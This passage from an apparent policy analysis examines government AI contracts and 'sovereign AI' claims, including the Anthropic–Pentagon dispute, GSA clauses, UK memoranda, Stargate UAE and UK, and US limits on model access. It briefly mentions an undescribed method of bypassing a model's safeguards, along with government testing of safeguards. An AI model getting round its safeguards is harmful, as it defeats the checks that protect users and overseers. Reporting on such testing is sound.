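- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which rests on a different law, by two votes to one.
- On 27 October GSA and Anthropic announced their new discount deal.

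So Claude was back in the civilian catalogue while the Pentagon still excluded it. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

Anthropic and the Pentagon both cited safety. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon argued that the restrictions were dangerous, and the court's majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

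GSA's March draft was part of the same dispute. It is dated February 2026, and its licence for "any lawful Government purpose" matches Hegseth's demand almost word for word. GSA was in effect proposing to extend the Pentagon's terms to civilian purchases of AI. It had dropped that part by June.

A purchase contract may give a government more control over safety than a memorandum does, since a customer can enforce terms and withhold money, but Anthropic's case only partly supports this. The government's power over the company came from a presidential directive and procurement security laws rather than the contract. GSA dropped Claude because of a dispute that civilian agencies were not party to, and no one had accused Anthropic of breaking its OneGov terms.

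The pressure also did not get Anthropic to accept the "all lawful uses" term, although the government could stop using Claude, and the Pentagon still can. When Anthropic announced the October deal, it discussed its security authorisations but not permitted uses, so agencies may still be buying Claude with both prohibitions in place.

Moreover, the government was trying to remove limits. Removing them would have revealed nothing new about what the model can do, and whether it would have made Claude safer depends on which side's account of the danger one accepts.

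The GSA AI clause is better evidence for the value of a contract. It lets an agency demand notice of weakened guardrails, run its own checks and suspend the product. DSIT has none of these rights under its memoranda. But the agency's rights apply only to products the government has bought, while AISI found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards without any purchase, and the companies fixed some of them. If either company stopped giving AISI access, DSIT could not use the memorandum to compel it to resume. GSA also could not use its clause to demand access to a model that the company had not yet put on sale.

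## What sovereignty means in each agreement

Sovereignty here means a government's control over the AI it relies on. OpenAI and the UK government use the word freely, and its meaning changes from one document to the next. It has at least five senses:

- Data location: the country's data stays on computers inside its borders.
- Legal reach: no foreign government can give the supplier orders about the service.
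- Hardware ownership: the country, or a company based there, owns the computers.
- Continuity: the service would keep running if the supplier or its government withdrew.
- Participation: the country's researchers and companies help to build the technology.

A country can have one kind of sovereignty and lack the others. If a US company stores British court records in a data centre near London, the records are in Britain but the company is still subject to US law.

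### How the texts use the word

In their memorandum, the UK government and OpenAI use "sovereign AI" to mean that Britain is to take part in research and development as well as buying the results. According to the UK government's press release *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, OpenAI may also explore building research infrastructure in the country.

Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, took the phrase to mean only that people in the UK would develop applications with OpenAI's technology. A firm that builds a legal-advice tool on ChatGPT takes part in the AI industry but has no say in how OpenAI trains the model.

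OpenAI has used "sovereign" in other senses. Its summary of the memorandum mentions "UK sovereign capability" under infrastructure, which suggests computers on British soil. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* is mainly about data location. It announces an option for business and university customers to keep their data in the UK, and an agreement for civil servants at the Ministry of Justice to use ChatGPT.

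The Anthropic memorandum sets no goal of sovereignty. Neither memorandum contains a promise of continuity, and nor does OpenAI's general offer to other governments.

### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 OpenAI announced a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi as the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gives the cluster's planned capacity as 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. The UAE would also invest in Stargate's data centres in the US, though OpenAI did not say how much. OpenAI said the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", which goes well beyond the school programmes OpenAI has set up elsewhere.

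The UAE has a substantial stake in the hardware. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the consortium that is building and investing in the wider campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The country's national security adviser, who is the president's brother, controls G42. But TechGist Africa's *G42’s Stargate UAE* reported that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster.

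The UAE also accepted a limit on its foreign policy. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Construction of Stargate UAE began in 2025. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April Iran's armed forces issued a video that showed a map of the Stargate site and warned that it was a potential target. The site is near an air base that hosts US troops. Reuters' sources expected the first phase to continue with added protection, but thought the rest of the 5-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, some underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

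On 26 October 2026, the first 200 megawatts were still "expected" to operate that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The partners were close to their own deadline, with no capacity yet reported as running.

OpenAI has nonetheless made new agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment funds and energy companies, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Funds from the region were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A shareholding might give Abu Dhabi some influence over OpenAI, but the company would still be subject to US law.

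### Stargate UK

The British project was smaller and less definite. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (September 2025) describes a partnership with Nvidia and the data-centre company Nscale to run OpenAI's models on computers in the UK for "specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters", such as public services, finance and national security. OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia AI chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time, meaning it would consider taking that capacity.

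OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before an expected share listing. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* identified copyright as the main regulatory complaint and named north Tyneside and Blyth, in the north-east of England, as the places affected. OpenAI appears not to have restarted the project by December 2026.

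Nscale had another setback in October, when Microsoft pulled out of an agreement to lease capacity at Nscale's planned data centre in Loughton (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions*, 2026). Loughton was not part of Stargate UK, but in both cases a British site depended on an American tenant that could withdraw.

The table applies the five senses to the two projects as their partners announced them.

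| Sense | Stargate UAE | Stargate UK |
|---|---|---|
| Data location | Yes, for work done at the site | Yes, for the specialist uses OpenAI named |
| Legal reach | US law binds the operators, OpenAI and Oracle | US law binds OpenAI |
| Hardware ownership | Probably shared between G42 and US partners | Presumably Nscale, a private company |
| Continuity | No published guarantee | No published guarantee |
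| Participation | Emirati companies build and invest; no announced role in developing models | Nvidia's chips include designs by the British company Arm; no announced role in developing models |

The UK can still keep data in the country without Stargate UK, because OpenAI offers local storage separately. However, the model that processes the data may run elsewhere.

### Estonia's localised ChatGPT

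Estonia's partnership involves no national data centre. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that draws on the country's curricula and teaching methods. In OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the company sets out what a partner government may change in such a version:

- Localisation may affect language and tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts.
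- If local law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the user must learn what type of information is missing and why.
- ChatGPT must also identify any information added.
- No partner may use the models for mass surveillance, persecution or large-scale manipulation.

OpenAI sets these rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, so Estonia helps adapt the product but has no authority over its limits. Students may well be better off for that, since the same rules would stop a less scrupulous government from quietly using a school assistant for propaganda. But the rules protect students by restricting the government, so it is odd to describe this arrangement as sovereignty.

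### Does a local data centre make a country sovereign?

OpenAI does not make the full argument in one place, but its case for local computing depends on something like this:

1. A country is sovereign over AI if it controls the AI that its public services depend on.
2. A data centre on its territory is under its law, so it controls what happens there.
3. A model running in that data centre needs nothing from abroad.
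4. Nobody abroad can therefore stop the service.
5. So a country with a local data centre running an American model is sovereign over its AI.

Territory only partly determines which country's law applies. British courts and regulators have power over a building in Tyneside and the people in it. But if OpenAI runs the model there, OpenAI is also subject to American law, and the two governments may want different things.

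The weakest claim is that the model needs nothing from abroad. In its security paper for OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI says that nobody will gain access to its models or systems "without our direct approval". It will review each new model before deployment, because some advanced models may carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments". A partner could therefore pay for a data centre and find that OpenAI will not install its best model there.

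The US government also has a part in these decisions. OpenAI says in the same paper that it is working with the American bodies that oversee export controls. Its guiding principles include extending "our technology leadership" and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. When it announced Stargate UAE, OpenAI mentioned "sovereign AI capability" and coordination with the US government in the same sentence. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but what it disclosed contradicts the idea that a partner would be free of foreign control.

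The argument works better for an open model, whose files anyone can download. A government that holds the files and owns the computers can keep the model running even if its developer objects. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that some countries prefer Chinese open models to American technology. By contrast, OpenAI controls access to the models its partnerships are built around.

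### When Washington restricted access

In 2026 the US government intervened at least three times in who could use or test a new American model.

The most drastic case began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Fable's launch. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the ban covered foreign governments, companies and individuals, and any location outside the US. It would therefore have included a copy in a British or Emirati data centre.

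Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order applied even to its foreign employees. It had to switch off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and argued that other public models could do what had been demonstrated. The UK's AISI had helped test those safeguards before launch, but British users were not exempt.

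After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, but the EU lost it only days later, according to Chatham House. On 26 June the US government let selected American organisations use Mythos again. Four days later it lifted the restrictions on both Mythos and Fable, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. European officials complained about their new dependence on decisions in Washington, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

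The White House then asked OpenAI in late June to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was a request and did not single out foreigners, but it let Washington choose who got access first.

The third case directly concerned the UK. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US had tested them. An American official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

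None of this broke either memorandum, but it shows that the UK cannot rely on a company's goodwill alone, because the company's own government may ask it to hold back.

These restrictions were short and applied only to the newest models. Anthropic's older models kept working throughout June, so a public service built on one of them would have carried on. The cases are good evidence that the US government will ration the most advanced AI, even among allies, but much weaker evidence that it would cut off an ordinary government chatbot.

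### The dependence criticism and OpenAI's reply

Kirkwood had warned in July 2025 that the UK was "trading away sovereignty" by bringing OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic into its public services. Kirkwood argued that OpenAI will probably favour start-ups that use its technology if it guides the government's adoption of AI, and that relying on the companies would make them harder to regulate. Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove called the OpenAI agreement evidence of a "credulous approach" to the industry's sales pitch.

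The memoranda are non-binding, so they could not create this dependence by themselves. It would come from later decisions, such as the Ministry of Justice agreement and the choice of Claude for the GOV.UK assistant. The events of 2026 support the critics' argument about legal reach more than their argument about regulation, because they show the US government's power over the suppliers but offer little evidence of the suppliers' power over the UK government.

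OpenAI replies that only a few countries can develop frontier models, the most advanced kind, and that the rest should adapt the best available AI to their needs. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026), who heads OpenAI for Countries, warns against waiting because countries that are behind may struggle to catch up. Osborne reports that some countries use three times as much of ChatGPT's advanced reasoning per person as others. But the comparison covers only ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether a country that relies on other AI is falling behind.

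OpenAI is right that most governments cannot build a rival to its best models. That is a good reason to buy from an American company, but it does not make the purchase sovereign in terms of legal reach or continuity. Governments can also avoid relying on one supplier without building everything themselves, by using several companies, keeping an open model in reserve or pooling resources with other countries. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, an AI company that competes for this business, told Axios in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that governments would work with American technology where possible and "build around what we can't".

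### The American version

The US government has similar worries about foreign AI, and GSA put them into its draft contract clause. The March 2026 version would have required contractors to use "only American AI Systems" and banned any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. That could have excluded much ordinary software, since American products often contain open-source code from other countries.

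GSA replaced the ban with a preference in the June revision, according to Crowell & Moring. Contractors must "maximize" their use of language models developed, managed and operated by US-incorporated companies that are subject to US law and free of foreign control. Incidental foreign components, such as open-source software and published research, are allowed if they create no security or control risk. GSA also asked for comments on the danger that a foreign owner could covertly change a model and so affect government data or decisions.

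The March draft would also have barred contractors from moving government data outside "agreed-upon premises or authorized services", or letting anyone access it from elsewhere, without the agency's written consent. GSA did not require the premises to be in the US, so each agency would have had to settle that in its own order.

The draft would also have provided for continuity by making the government's licence irrevocable for the length of the contract and letting agencies export their data in a form another system could use. This would have helped an agency replace a supplier, although the supplier would have kept ownership of the underlying model.

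GSA can ask for American control because the leading suppliers are American. If DSIT adopted the June test with "UK" in place of "US", OpenAI and Anthropic would both fail it.
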